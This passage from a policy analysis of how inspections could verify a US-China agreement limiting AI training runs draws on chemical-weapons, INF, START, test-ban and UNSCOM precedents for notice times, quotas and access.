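Suppose A and B are the United States and China, and A suspects the warehouse. The need to protect sources would still discourage A from requesting an inspection if its evidence came from the engineer, especially under a draft like Scher and colleagues', which gives B a seat on the body that weighs the evidence. That need would matter less if A could cite shared data, such as a shortfall in B's chip inventory, because B would learn nothing new from the request.

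Retaliation would be a greater concern than it was in the chemical cases. The United States and China both run large computing sites for their armed forces and intelligence services, and each would want to see the other's. An American demand to enter the warehouse could bring Chinese inspectors to an American military data centre within days. Unlike chemical inspectors at an air base, they would be there to examine the machines that do the secret work.

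Whether A should fear a clean result depends on what the agreement forbids. If it limits only the size of training runs, B is in the same position as the Novichok laboratory. A ban on undeclared clusters gives A a better chance of finding a violation, because racks are harder to remove than files, but the advantage is smaller for a cluster of a few hundred chips.

A request for inspection would be a greater diplomatic insult between two powers that also have to manage trade and nuclear weapons. But in Syria, Washington fired 76 missiles instead of requesting an inspection. A could not safely do that to a Chinese data centre, so a request would be among the mildest of its serious options.

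Fact-finding missions would be of little use to A because they start from evidence of an attack, such as a crater or a patient, and a secret training run leaves none. A could ask for consultations or an invitation, but a guilty B would willingly consult for five weeks, the delay between notice and visit at Barzah. In that time, a cluster of 1,000 chips could finish three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP on the earlier assumptions.

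The option to request a challenge inspection also looks like a weaker deterrent for AI than for chemical weapons. A government that expected a lasting lead from a hidden model would have more to gain than Assad did from his undeclared bombs, and it could reasonably doubt that its rival would ever make the first request.

### Writing a right that governments would use

Most of these obstacles make a request look like an accusation, and an agreement could change that by making inspections routine. It might require each power to carry out, say, five challenge inspections in the other's territory every year, whether or not it suspected anything. If only one of the five rested on secret intelligence, B could not tell which, so the engineer would be safer. Clean results would also be normal and embarrass nobody. In the earlier calculation, if the harm from a clean result fell to a fifth of the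 value of proof and the cost of asking fell to almost nothing, a request would be worthwhile with about a one-in-six chance of finding proof.

Regular challenge inspections would require both sides to open innocent sites to their rivals several times a year, and their intelligence services would resist. Some inspections would be a formality, and a guilty government might welcome those as evidence of its good faith. But the practice would keep visas, aircraft and trained teams ready, which the OPCW has not fully achieved through exercises at friendly sites.

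An annual maximum on challenge inspections protects each side against harassment and limits retaliation, which might make the right to request them easier to accept. But it doesn't give anyone a reason to request one. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no maximum and has had no requests, and challenge inspections could also go unused under the limit of 20 in Scher and colleagues' draft. A required minimum would do more to prevent disuse.

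Negotiators could also let the inspectorate request inspections. *The CWC challenge inspection scheme*, a law journal article, points out that only a member state can do so under the chemical convention. If an AI secretariat could act on tips from any government, a state would not have to accuse another openly, and the accused state would have no obvious target for retaliation. Two precedents are discouraging. The International Atomic Energy Agency can ask for special inspections but has rarely done so. In the Shayrat case, the OPCW's Director-General had Syria's written invitation and still sent nobody, partly because he had to consider his staff's safety and his organisation's reputation for fairness. An AI secretariat that depended on American and Chinese money would have even more reason for caution.

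The agreement could make some inspections automatic. If B's declared sites held fewer chips than the register listed, by more than an agreed number, and B could not account for the missing chips within a few days, inspectors would visit the sites that monitors thought most likely to hold them. If B's chips had never been on the register and only the engineer knew about the warehouse, A would still have to decide whether to ask for an inspection.

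## Short-notice inspections in the US-Soviet missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union routinely inspected each other's missile sites at short notice, whereas the chemical convention's members never made challenge inspections routine. From July 1988, US and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases without either government having to accuse the other of anything. They could visit only sites on a list that both governments had agreed beforehand. Under such an arrangement, A's inspectors could visit any of B's declared data centres within about two days, but they could not ask to see the undeclared warehouse.

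Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the first of these agreements, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

### Why Washington stopped asking to go anywhere

The United States presented a draft treaty in March 1987 and wanted the right to inspect suspected sites anywhere. By July the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to parts of the American verification plan, according to the negotiating history in the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. That summer the Soviet Union said it would accept inspections anywhere, provided they applied to American sites too. The United States then dropped the demand.

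American officials argued that they no longer needed it. At a summit in Reykjavik the previous October, the two leaders had discussed letting each side keep missiles with 100 warheads, but on 22 July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up all of them. If each side could keep some, an inspector who found a missile in a shed would have to work out whether it put that side over its limit. Once both sides had destroyed theirs, any missile would be a violation. A total ban does make a discovery easier to interpret, but it does not make a hidden missile easier to find.

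The other reason was that Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in the United States. The armed forces, the intelligence agencies and weapons manufacturers did not want them in buildings that had nothing to do with these missiles. The United States made the same retreat in the chemical weapons talks four years later.

### Naming the site after landing

Each side could make a fixed number of surprise visits a year, called quota inspections, to sites it chose from the list. The treaty's Inspection Protocol, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, set the timetable.

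| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The inspecting side announces that a team is coming | at least 16 hours before landing |
| The team leader names the site | 4 to 24 hours after landing |
| The host stops moving missiles and launchers out of the site | within 1 hour of the naming |
| The host delivers the team to the site | within 9 hours of the naming |
| The host finishes its briefing | within 1 hour of the team's arrival |
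| The team inspects | up to 24 hours, or 32 if the host agrees |

The site therefore had at most ten hours' warning. Under the chemical convention, by contrast, the host learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands. The US and Soviet governments had exchanged diagrams of every site when they signed, so they did not have to argue about the perimeter. On the earlier labour figures, B would need 125 to 500 people to clear a hall of 10,000 chips in ten hours.

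The host government learned that inspectors were coming 20 to 40 hours before it learned which site they would visit. A government hiding a violation could start clearing the site at the first announcement, but it would have to do so before every visit, including visits to other sites. If country A made 20 visits a year, country B would have to stop its training run and load the lorries 20 times, while A used satellites to look for a building that emptied whenever an inspection team took off. If B left everything in place instead, inspectors would eventually choose that site and find the violation.

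The protocol was also designed to avoid the kind of delays that kept the chemical inspectors in Tucker's hypothetical case in Amsterdam. Each side gave the other a list of up to 200 inspectors, who received visas valid for at least two years. The teams flew in their own aircraft, which had standing clearance to land at named airports in cities such as Moscow, Irkutsk and Washington.

### Quotas and the count of visits

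The right to quota inspections lasted 13 years. Each side could make 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five, so the most that either could make was

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185.

The treaty allowed other inspections besides those under the quota. Between 30 and 90 days after it took effect, each side could visit nearly all the other's listed sites to check the opening declarations. Inspectors also watched the destruction of missiles and confirmed that bases had closed. According to an official American count published by FAS, made while inspections were still under way, the US had carried out 452 inspections since July 1988 and escorted 270 foreign teams. Neither figure includes the permanent monitors at two factories.

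Under the US-Soviet missile treaties, inspectors could use their quota of short-notice visits on former missile sites, so a government could not escape inspection by taking a site off the list and then reusing it. An AI agreement would need the same rule for data centres that a country had declared and later reported as shut.

The treaty also covered sites in other countries. American missiles were in West Germany, Britain, Italy and Belgium, with a base ready in the Netherlands, and Soviet missiles were in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. The two powers got these governments' consent to inspections there, and neither could use more than half its yearly quota of visits in any one country. Negotiators could make similar arrangements if B rented computing power abroad, as long as the country that housed the chips agreed.

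### What inspectors could open

The INF Treaty protected secrets mostly by using size to limit what inspectors could look inside. Inspectors could go anywhere within a site and look inside any building, vehicle or container large enough to hold a banned missile, one of its stages or its launcher. They could measure a smaller container from the outside but not open it. Only the hosts could take photographs, using the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print.

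This rule protected almost everything on a base except missiles, because missiles are large. It would protect much less in B's data centre, because servers are small. Scher and colleagues' draft allows two undeclared servers, which would fit into a cupboard. Inspectors allowed to open anything large enough to hold a third could therefore look into nearly every room.

Inspectors could not rely on size to spot banned missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory in Russia, which made both the banned SS-20 and a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25. The SS-25 was slightly larger, so an SS-20 could have left the factory inside what looked like an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). The treaty therefore let up to 30 American monitors live at Votkinsk and watch the gate for up to 13 years. Soviet monitors did the same at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah. At bases, inspectors could also tell the two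 missiles apart by holding radiation detectors against a closed launch canister, since an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one.

The closest AI equivalent would be gate monitors at a chip factory, who would help to trace chips from the factory onward, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. But chips would be harder to monitor than missiles, because 16 H100s would fit in the boot of a car, while a rocket stage cannot leave a factory unnoticed.

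### Suspect sites that were on a list

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, limited long-range missiles and bombers instead of abolishing them. Inspectors therefore had to count the weapons that remained, which required more kinds of visit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, which reproduces the US government's commentary, describes 12 types. Three were displays, where one side showed the other its weapons so that inspectors could recognise them later. Others dealt with new sites, closures and the destruction of weapons. The table shows the main types that continued year after year.

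| Type | What inspectors checked | Limit for each side |
|---|---|---|
| Data update | whether the weapons at a site matched the latest declaration | 15 a year, shared with suspect-site inspections |
| Suspect-site | whether a listed plant was secretly assembling mobile missiles | within the same 15 |
| Reentry vehicle | whether a missile carried more warheads than its type was supposed to | 10 a year |
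| Formerly declared facility | whether a closed site had stayed closed | 3 a year |
| Post-exercise dispersal | whether mobile missiles had returned to base | up to 40% of the bases involved |

Unlike challenge inspections, "suspect-site inspections" could take place only at plants that both governments had put on a list. Suspicion about any other factory did not give inspectors the right to enter it. The inspectors were looking for covert assembly of mobile intercontinental missiles or their first stages. The list named three sites on each side, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START*. A later agreement removed a Russian site, Bershet', according to the U.S. Department of Defense.

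START I had a different procedure for those places, the "visit with special right of access". A party with an urgent concern could call a special session of the joint commission that oversaw the treaty and propose a date, location and rules for a visit. The other party could accept or offer another way to settle the matter. A government had seven days to reply to a request for more information, and the session could last up to 30 days. The US commentary, on FAS's website, calls such visits the rough equivalent of a suspect-site inspection with a "right of refusal".

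A host with something to hide could therefore refuse, or keep talking until the session ended. Refusing did not breach the treaty, but the accuser could draw its own conclusions.

START I made small improvements to the INF rules based on experience. A government could reject a proposed inspector only for specific reasons, such as a criminal conviction or an earlier expulsion, whereas China could turn down any inspector under the AI draft. A team already in the country could go on to a second site, which got no more warning than it would have if the team had just flown in. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet side had billed the Americans for parking and guarding their aircraft, while the Americans had not charged for the same service, so START I made the host pay.

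Brigadier General Gregory Govan of the US On-Site Inspection Agency said shortly before the first START inspections in March 1995 that "the heart of START really is the information exchange". Inspectors checked what each government had declared. If a government declared 40 missiles at a base and inspectors counted 43, they had found a violation. The host could not know which base they would count next. Such visits could also reveal activity at a closed base, but not missiles in a forest store that nobody had declared.

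### Satellites for everywhere else

The parties relied on their own satellites and other national technical means to monitor unlisted places, and wrote rules to make that work. The INF Treaty allowed missiles only at listed sites or in transit between them for up to 25 days. Neither side could add bases to the list. A single photograph of a missile launcher anywhere else would therefore show a breach, whatever the launcher was doing there. The ban on undeclared clusters in Scher and colleagues' draft works the same way.

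Each side also promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or to hide missiles from them, apart from ordinary camouflage during training. The INF Treaty added a rule for bases with longer-range mobile missiles, where a government might have hidden banned ones. Six times a year, for up to three years, either side could ask the other to open the roofs of all the launcher shelters at one base and put the missiles outside. The host had six hours to do this and had to keep the missiles in view until 12 hours after the request, so the other side could check the base by satellite without sending inspectors.

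Satellites were well suited to monitoring missiles for reasons that do not apply to AI. A launcher is a distinctive vehicle that has to go outdoors to be used, and its crew must train. The treaty also banned flight tests, which other states can observe, so a secret stock of missiles would have become less reliable every year. B's server racks arrive in ordinary lorries and never leave the building, and B can test a model without anyone outside noticing.

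Even for missiles, short-notice inspections did not settle disputes. The quota visits ended in 2001, when the 13-year inspection period ran out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a research organisation in Washington, recounts that from at least 2013 the United States raised concerns that Russia was violating the treaty with a new ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied that the missile's range was illegal, and the United States had no right to send inspectors to find out. After years of accusations, the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

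### The end of the visits

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year, as Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023) reported. Up to ten could be at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. The treaty dropped the earlier list of suspect sites and the permanent monitors at Votkinsk.

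The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections by March 2020, when they agreed to pause them because of the pandemic. The United States was ready to resume by June 2022, but Russia refused, according to The Washington Times (2023). In August Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors, complaining that Western sanctions and visa rules kept its own inspectors from travelling. The State Department declared Russia in breach in January 2023. Satellites can count silos but cannot show how many warheads a missile carries, and the department told Congress that without visits it could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads throughout 2022, The Washington Times reported.

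The pause made it easy for Russia to refuse inspections without expelling anyone, because it could simply decline to resume a practice that both sides had stopped for a good reason. An AI agreement could limit this risk by setting a date on which any suspension of inspections ends unless both parties renew it. Such a date would not have stopped Vladimir Putin from suspending Russia's participation in the whole treaty in February 2023, though he promised to keep to its numerical limits.

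New START expired on 5 February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast on arms control, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By October the Russian newspaper Kommersant was writing that no treaty, informal understanding or negotiation remained. Putin had offered to keep the treaty's limits for a time, but Washington did not want to restrict its arsenal while China was expanding its own.

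Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear weapons at their November meeting in Shenzhen. They promised further dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement (Kang 2026, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*). China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and it wants them to make large cuts before it accepts limits. China was never a party to the INF or START treaties, so it and the United States would begin AI inspections without the three decades of practice that Washington had with Moscow.

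## On-site inspections under the nuclear test ban

The missile treaties worked partly because both sides had agreed how many surprise inspections each could make. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on such a number for a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no quota, and an international council decides whether to approve each request. The treaty has not come into force, so its inspectors have only searched for simulated explosions.

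### Three or seven

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as a small earthquake does, and the instruments of the early 1960s often could not distinguish the two. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some of the unexplained shocks.

The Soviet proposal of three inspections predated the science that the two sides argued over. According to a chronology in TIME, Moscow proposed three in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20, and withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

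The United States originally based the number of inspections it wanted on a ratio. Dean (1963), the chief US negotiator, recalled in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that he had asked the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, for one inspection for every five unidentified events. Soviet scientists counted at most 60 such events a year, which meant 12 inspections. If there were 100, as American scientists thought possible, the United States would want 20. Dean added that better instruments might reduce the number of inspections to between eight and ten. Kuznetsov rejected any link between the number of events and the number of inspections.

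American officials disagreed about how many suspicious events to expect and how many inspections to require. On 6 February 1963 the head of the US disarmament agency, William Foster, expected 40 to 50 unexplained events a year and thought intelligence could explain up to half of them. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963) records that US policy was still ten inspections but that he would accept six. Twelve days later the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, put the number of suspicious events at about 60 and thought that six inspections, or eight to ten, would be enough.

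A simple model shows what seismology could contribute. Suppose 25 unexplained events remain each year after intelligence has cleared the others, and inspectors choose among them at random. The table gives the chance that they visit the site of at least one secret test.

| Secret tests among the 25 events | 3 inspections | 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 28% |
| 5 | 50% | 84% |

Seismologists could estimate how many events would remain unexplained, but not whether a 50% chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev. Daley calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept. Foster's staff thought the Soviet Union could get away with one small test, or perhaps a few, but not a useful series. CIA director John McCone thought it could hide a useful series by spreading the tests over several places, according to the State Department's *Memorandum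 for the Record, February 19* (1963).

Dean also told Kuznetsov that a quota of two or three inspections would amount to one, because the United States would always want to keep an inspection in reserve and using the first would start a quarrel over whether it could use the others. Under an AI agreement, A might likewise save its last inspection for a better lead while training continued in B's warehouse.

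Khrushchev may have believed that Washington had already agreed to his number of inspections. Dean and Kuznetsov had talked without an interpreter, and Soviet officials came away thinking that Dean had offered two to four. Khrushchev accepted that offer in a letter of 19 December 1962. Kennedy (1963) welcomed his acceptance of the principle, but Dean insisted that his own figure had been eight to ten. In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Rusk noted that the American editor Norman Cousins, back from Moscow, had reported that Soviet leaders felt they had been "hoodwinked". After that, Khrushchev would have found it harder to offer more inspections.

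Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, proposed a way to give each side close to the number of inspections it wanted. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, he pointed out that 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kurile Islands and 35% in Kamchatka, remote areas with few military secrets. He suggested 15 inspections over five years for the whole country, with no more than four in any year, and another 10 for the Kuriles alone, with no more than three in any year. Khrushchev would keep his average of three a year for the Soviet heartland, and the Americans could make up to seven inspections in a single year.

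When the final talks opened on 15 July 1963, Khrushchev said he would not allow any inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban and signed a more limited treaty in August.

Wiesner's arrangement might suit an AI agreement better than a single national limit. B could accept many inspections in commercial data centre districts and only a few near military bases. The agreement would need to bar B from building new clusters in the low-quota areas, because a government can choose where to build a data centre but not where earthquakes happen.

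### What a request may rest on

The 1996 treaty bans nuclear explosions of any size. It created the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna, which runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. Any party may request an inspection on another's territory. Under the treaty text, reproduced in Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), a request must be based on data from the network, technical information from a state's national technical means, or both.

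When a government supports an inspection request with information it gathered itself, it must have done so in keeping with "generally recognized principles of international law". Most governments read this as excluding espionage. This rule was a compromise between the United States, which wanted to use its own satellites and sensors, and China, which wanted requests to be based on the international monitoring network.

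Under this rule, A could submit its satellite images of the warehouse but not the engineer's account, because the account isn't technical information. B's claim that the warehouse is a cold store already explains what the images show. An AI agreement that copied the rule would exclude the evidence most likely to reveal a small cluster. A would not have to expose the engineer, but it would probably not get its inspection.

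If a state makes a frivolous or abusive inspection request, the Executive Council can make it pay for the preparations and suspend its rights to request inspections and to sit on the Council.

### From the request to the search

The Executive Council has 51 members, and an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 vote for it, so abstentions and absences have the same effect as votes against. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. An earlier draft of the test ban required a simple majority of 26, but negotiators raised the threshold to 30 in August 1996 to satisfy China.

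| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General informs the suspected state |
| 72 hours after being asked | The suspected state gives its explanation |
| 96 hours after the request | The Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | The inspectors land |
| 72 hours after landing | The inspectors begin work in the search area |
| 25 days after approval | The inspectors report on progress |
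| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it |

The suspected state therefore has more than five days' warning before the inspectors land, and can have almost nine before they start work. To prevent further delay, the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* requires states to issue visas to approved inspectors within 48 hours of an application.

The voting rule changes once the inspection has begun. After the progress report, the inspection continues unless a majority of all Council members vote to stop it. A government that narrowly failed to block the inspection in the first vote would then need 26 votes to stop it. An extension needs a majority in favour and can add up to 70 days, for a maximum of 130 days from approval.

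Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres, an area larger than Berlin, because seismometers can locate an explosion only roughly. The area must be continuous and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. Apart from drilling crews, the team may have no more than 40 people in the country at one time, which is one person for every 25 square kilometres of the largest permitted area.

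In the first phase, inspectors fly over the area, photograph it, measure radiation, take samples and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they can use slower methods such as ground-penetrating radar and magnetic surveys. Drilling into a suspected cavity requires a separate majority vote. The host may restrict access to sensitive places of up to four square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total.

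A search area of this size would stop B from escaping inspection by moving its servers to a garage two streets away, but the inspectors would still need to get into the garage. Under the test ban, they may enter buildings only after the first phase, and only if they show the host that they cannot do their work from outside. This restriction does little to hinder inspectors when the evidence is underground, but in an AI inspection nearly all of it is indoors.

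### Gases that decay

The best proof of an underground nuclear explosion is radioactive gas. Nuclear fission produces xenon-133, and neutrons from the explosion turn calcium in the surrounding rock into argon-37. Because these gases hardly react with anything, they can travel up through cracks in the rock. Half of any quantity of xenon-133 decays in about 5.2 days and half of any argon-37 in about 35 days, so the amount left after t days is

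2^(−t ÷ half-life).

| Days since the explosion | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 84% |
| 30 | 2% | 55% |
| 60 | 0.04% | 30% |
| 130 | practically none | 8% |

During each week of argument in the Council, more than half the remaining xenon-133 would decay. The inspectors also cannot rely on a single early sample, because the gas may still be underground. In 1993 American scientists set off about a kiloton of chemical explosive some 400 metres beneath Nevada, with two tracer gases. One took 50 days to reach the surface and the other more than a year. By day 50, about a seven-hundredth of the xenon-133 from a nuclear test would remain, though sensitive instruments might still detect it. The treaty therefore sets deadlines of a few days at the start but allows an inspection to last for months.

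Xenon-133 is weaker evidence than argon-37, because reactors and factories that make medical isotopes also release it. Inspectors would want to find both gases, along with aftershocks or a collapsed surface.

The timetable suits the test ban because the host has little control over the evidence. A guilty government can take down a drilling rig and may try to seal the cracks, but it cannot empty the cavity or make argon decay faster. B, however, could remove or destroy its files and chips before inspectors landed on the sixth day. Staying for 130 days would not bring them back, although it would help inspectors trace suppliers and interview staff.

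### Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The CTBTO tests its procedures in integrated field exercises, in which inspectors search for signs of a fictional nuclear explosion. The first took place in 2008 at the former Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, where inspectors had to distinguish any new evidence from the craters, tunnels and contamination left by real tests. The organisers brought about 50 tonnes of equipment to that exercise and about 150 tonnes to the next, held in 2014 near the Dead Sea in Jordan. Some 200 people played the inspectors and the inspected state there for five weeks, and the inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques that the treaty allows.

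The third exercise was planned for Sri Lanka in 2025 (CTBTO, *Sri Lanka to host next on-site inspection integrated field exercise in 2025*), and inspectors rehearsed for it on 382 square kilometres of hills in Hungary, according to Scoop. The exercise was moved to Namibia, with field work scheduled from 10 October to 20 November 2026, according to CTBTO (2025).

In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers wrote that the inspection team would enter through the port of Walvis Bay, set up its base in Swakopmund and search up to 1,000 square kilometres of the coastal Erongo region. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, took part. The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that the planners had placed evidence in the desert, none of it nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state,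 and others the governments that had requested the inspection.

Field exercises test whether inspectors can find planted clues and work with a host who is playing a part, but they are much less informative about speed. A poster presented at a CTBTO conference, *the gap between On-Site Inspection and Integrated Field Exercise* (2025), calls some artificiality unavoidable because the organisers can choose the location. Namibia confirmed almost a year in advance that it would host an exercise. *La Namibie accueille un exercice international contre les essais nucléaires* (Africanews, 2026) reports that the organisers sent about 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air. In a real case, the inspectors would have to land within six days of the request, so they would have to begin with whatever fitted on a plane. Even 30 people and six tonnes of equipment were hard to move in Tucker's chemical weapons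 scenario.

An exercise also cannot show how a host that had violated the treaty would behave. The trial chemical inspections had the same limit, though hosts learned from them how to protect their secrets.

### Practice without a right

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. Although 188 states have signed, none can yet request a real inspection, so the United States cannot use one to check its accusation that China has tested in secret, which China denies. Floyd told Kommersant that the treaty's monitoring network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but will never detect explosions close to zero. On-site inspections are one of the treaty's ways to settle doubts about smaller explosions.

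The monitoring network has achieved more than the inspections. It was designed to detect explosions of 1,000 tonnes, and more than 90% of its 337 planned facilities are ready. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but still operates the 32 facilities on its territory and sends their data to Vienna. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996 and fewer than a dozen since, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). Inspections explain little of that decline, because no government has ever had to fear one. The network, governments' voluntary moratoriums and the political damage a test would cause are likelier causes.

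The American and Chinese governments could rehearse AI inspections in the same way before either had accepted a limit on training. One team could run a prohibited job in a borrowed data hall, then have a day to wipe the disks and remove the racks while a second team waited outside. The second team would then inspect the hall and report what it thought had happened, and the hosts would reveal what they had done. The exercise would test how much evidence survives, which no experiment has yet done. It would also produce a list of approved inspectors and some experience with visas and customs. However, it would teach both sides how to hide a cluster better.

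An agreement between only the United States and China could avoid waiting for 44 ratifications, but it would still need theirs. Both signed the test ban on the day it opened for signature in September 1996, but the US Senate voted against ratification in 1999 and China has never ratified. They are two of the nine states still missing from the required 44.

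## No-notice inspections in Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Unlike the test ban's inspectors, who have only practised with people playing the host, UN inspectors in Iraq from 1991 to 1998 dealt with a government that was hiding weapons programmes. They had the right to enter any site without notice, and no council voted on where they went. Iraq still kept some of its most important secrets for four years, and they came out mostly through documents and defectors.

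### Terms for a defeated state

A US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in February 1991. On 3 April the UN Security Council set the ceasefire terms in Resolution 687. Iraq had to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range of more than 150 kilometres, and it had 15 days to declare them. The Council gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for the rest. Iraq accepted the terms on 6 April, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*.

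The Council had ways to enforce these terms. It had embargoed Iraq's oil since the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. It adopted the resolutions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made them legally binding and allowed the Council to authorise force (Zanders, Hart and colleagues, 2003, *Non-Compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention*). In August 1991, after Iraq's first refusals, *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)* demanded "immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access" to sites, equipment and records.

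UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, decided which undeclared sites to inspect. Governments gave him tips but did not have to make formal accusations. David Kay, an American who led several of the early nuclear teams, recalled in Kay and Sutterlin (2000), *Interview with David Kay*, that he had papers in which Ekeus had already designated a site and only his own signature was missing. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, both Washington and Beijing would have to agree to each visit.

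Iraq also had the burden of proof. It had to disclose everything, and the inspectors checked what it disclosed. In August 1998 Iraq tried to reverse this by telling UNSCOM to either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused because Iraq controlled the evidence.

Iraq accepted these inspection terms only after losing a war, and the United States and China would be unlikely to grant them to each other. The Iraqi case still shows how much inspectors can achieve with a right of immediate access, even against a government determined to thwart them.

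### The convoy of June 1991

The first IAEA team spent most of its visit, from 14 to 22 May 1991, checking Iraq's declaration at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research centre. It found nothing suspicious. According to Kay, American analysts had seen Iraqis burying large objects beside Tuwaitha just before the team arrived, but assumed they were clearing bomb damage. As the inspectors boarded their plane home, the Iraqis started digging the objects up. One analyst recognised the unusual shapes from another site he had studied during the war.

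A second team arrived on 22 June. The inspectors wanted to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs, but the US government refused. The officials could then say they had no idea what the inspectors were looking for. The IAEA was also still following its peacetime habit of telling the host at least 24 hours ahead, and 48 if possible, where a team would go. At one point the escorts drove the team to the wrong place and insisted it was the right one, until an inspector produced a satellite navigation receiver.

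Guards turned the inspectors away from the army barracks at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, on 23 and 25 June, although they had a right to immediate access. Iraq let the inspectors in on 26 June. One speaker at that day's UN Security Council meeting said Iraq had spent several days removing equipment.

The IAEA then recalled the team's leader and about half its members, leaving Kay with five or six people. American intelligence had found the objects again, at a base near Falluja, a few kilometres beyond a base the team had already tried to inspect. Kay discussed his plan with colleagues while walking beside noisy roads, because the hotel rooms were bugged. When the Iraqis asked where he was going the next day, he said the team was going "toward" the earlier base, and counted on them to miss the difference between "toward" and "to".

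On 28 June Kay's driver followed the Iraqi escort until they were about 300 metres past the correct gate, then made a U-turn across the central strip. The rest of the convoy drove on. The commander of the base refused to let Kay in but allowed three inspectors to watch from a water tower inside the fence. Ninety seconds into their video, dust rose behind the base. Satellite analysts had told Kay there was no rear exit, but they had missed a small emergency exit.

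More than 85 vehicles were leaving, some of them tank transporters loaded with calutrons, which use large magnets to enrich uranium. Inspectors drove after them and took photographs while Iraqi soldiers fired into the air. The UN Security Council condemned Iraq the same day and sent Ekeus and the head of the IAEA to Baghdad (*Note by the President of the Security Council*, 1991). On 7 July Iraq admitted to a substantial secret enrichment programme (IAEA, *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations*, 1991).

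Arriving without notice did not get the inspectors into the base, but it put them close enough to see the equipment leave. They succeeded because calutrons are enormous and the lorries carried them uncovered. If B tried to empty its hall of 10,000 chips, inspectors could photograph the 16 lorries in the same way, but closed lorries full of servers look like any others. Unless the inspectors had the right to stop and open one, their photographs would not show what the lorries carried.

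The United States refused to share photographs, which delayed the team by days. A might likewise have good satellite images of the warehouse, but if it told inspectors the location without showing B the evidence, B could keep asking the inspectors what they meant.

### Four days in a car park

Kay returned in September with a team of 44. The inspectors found many documents on Iraq's attempt to build a nuclear weapon, and Iraqi officials took some of them away. When the inspectors refused to hand over a second set, Iraq would not let them leave the site with it, and they stayed in the car park for four days. The president of the Security Council said that only UNSCOM could judge which documents its inspectors were entitled to see, and threatened enforcement by member states. Iraq then let the team go with the papers, according to UNSCOM.

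The outcome of an inspection depended on the threat behind it. In July 1998, inspectors at Iraq's air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions that Iraq had used in the 1980s. Iraqi officials took it from the chief inspector, and the Security Council, by then deeply divided, demanded its return without success. According to the notes the team had managed to take, Iraq had dropped about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs than it claimed, leaving those bombs unaccounted for.

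The September papers were also readable, so the inspectors only had to keep hold of them. If inspectors seized an encrypted disk in B's warehouse and guarded it in a car park for four days, they would still need the key to read it. An AI agreement that gives inspectors a right to records should therefore also require the host to decrypt them.

### Rules for sensitive sites, 1996

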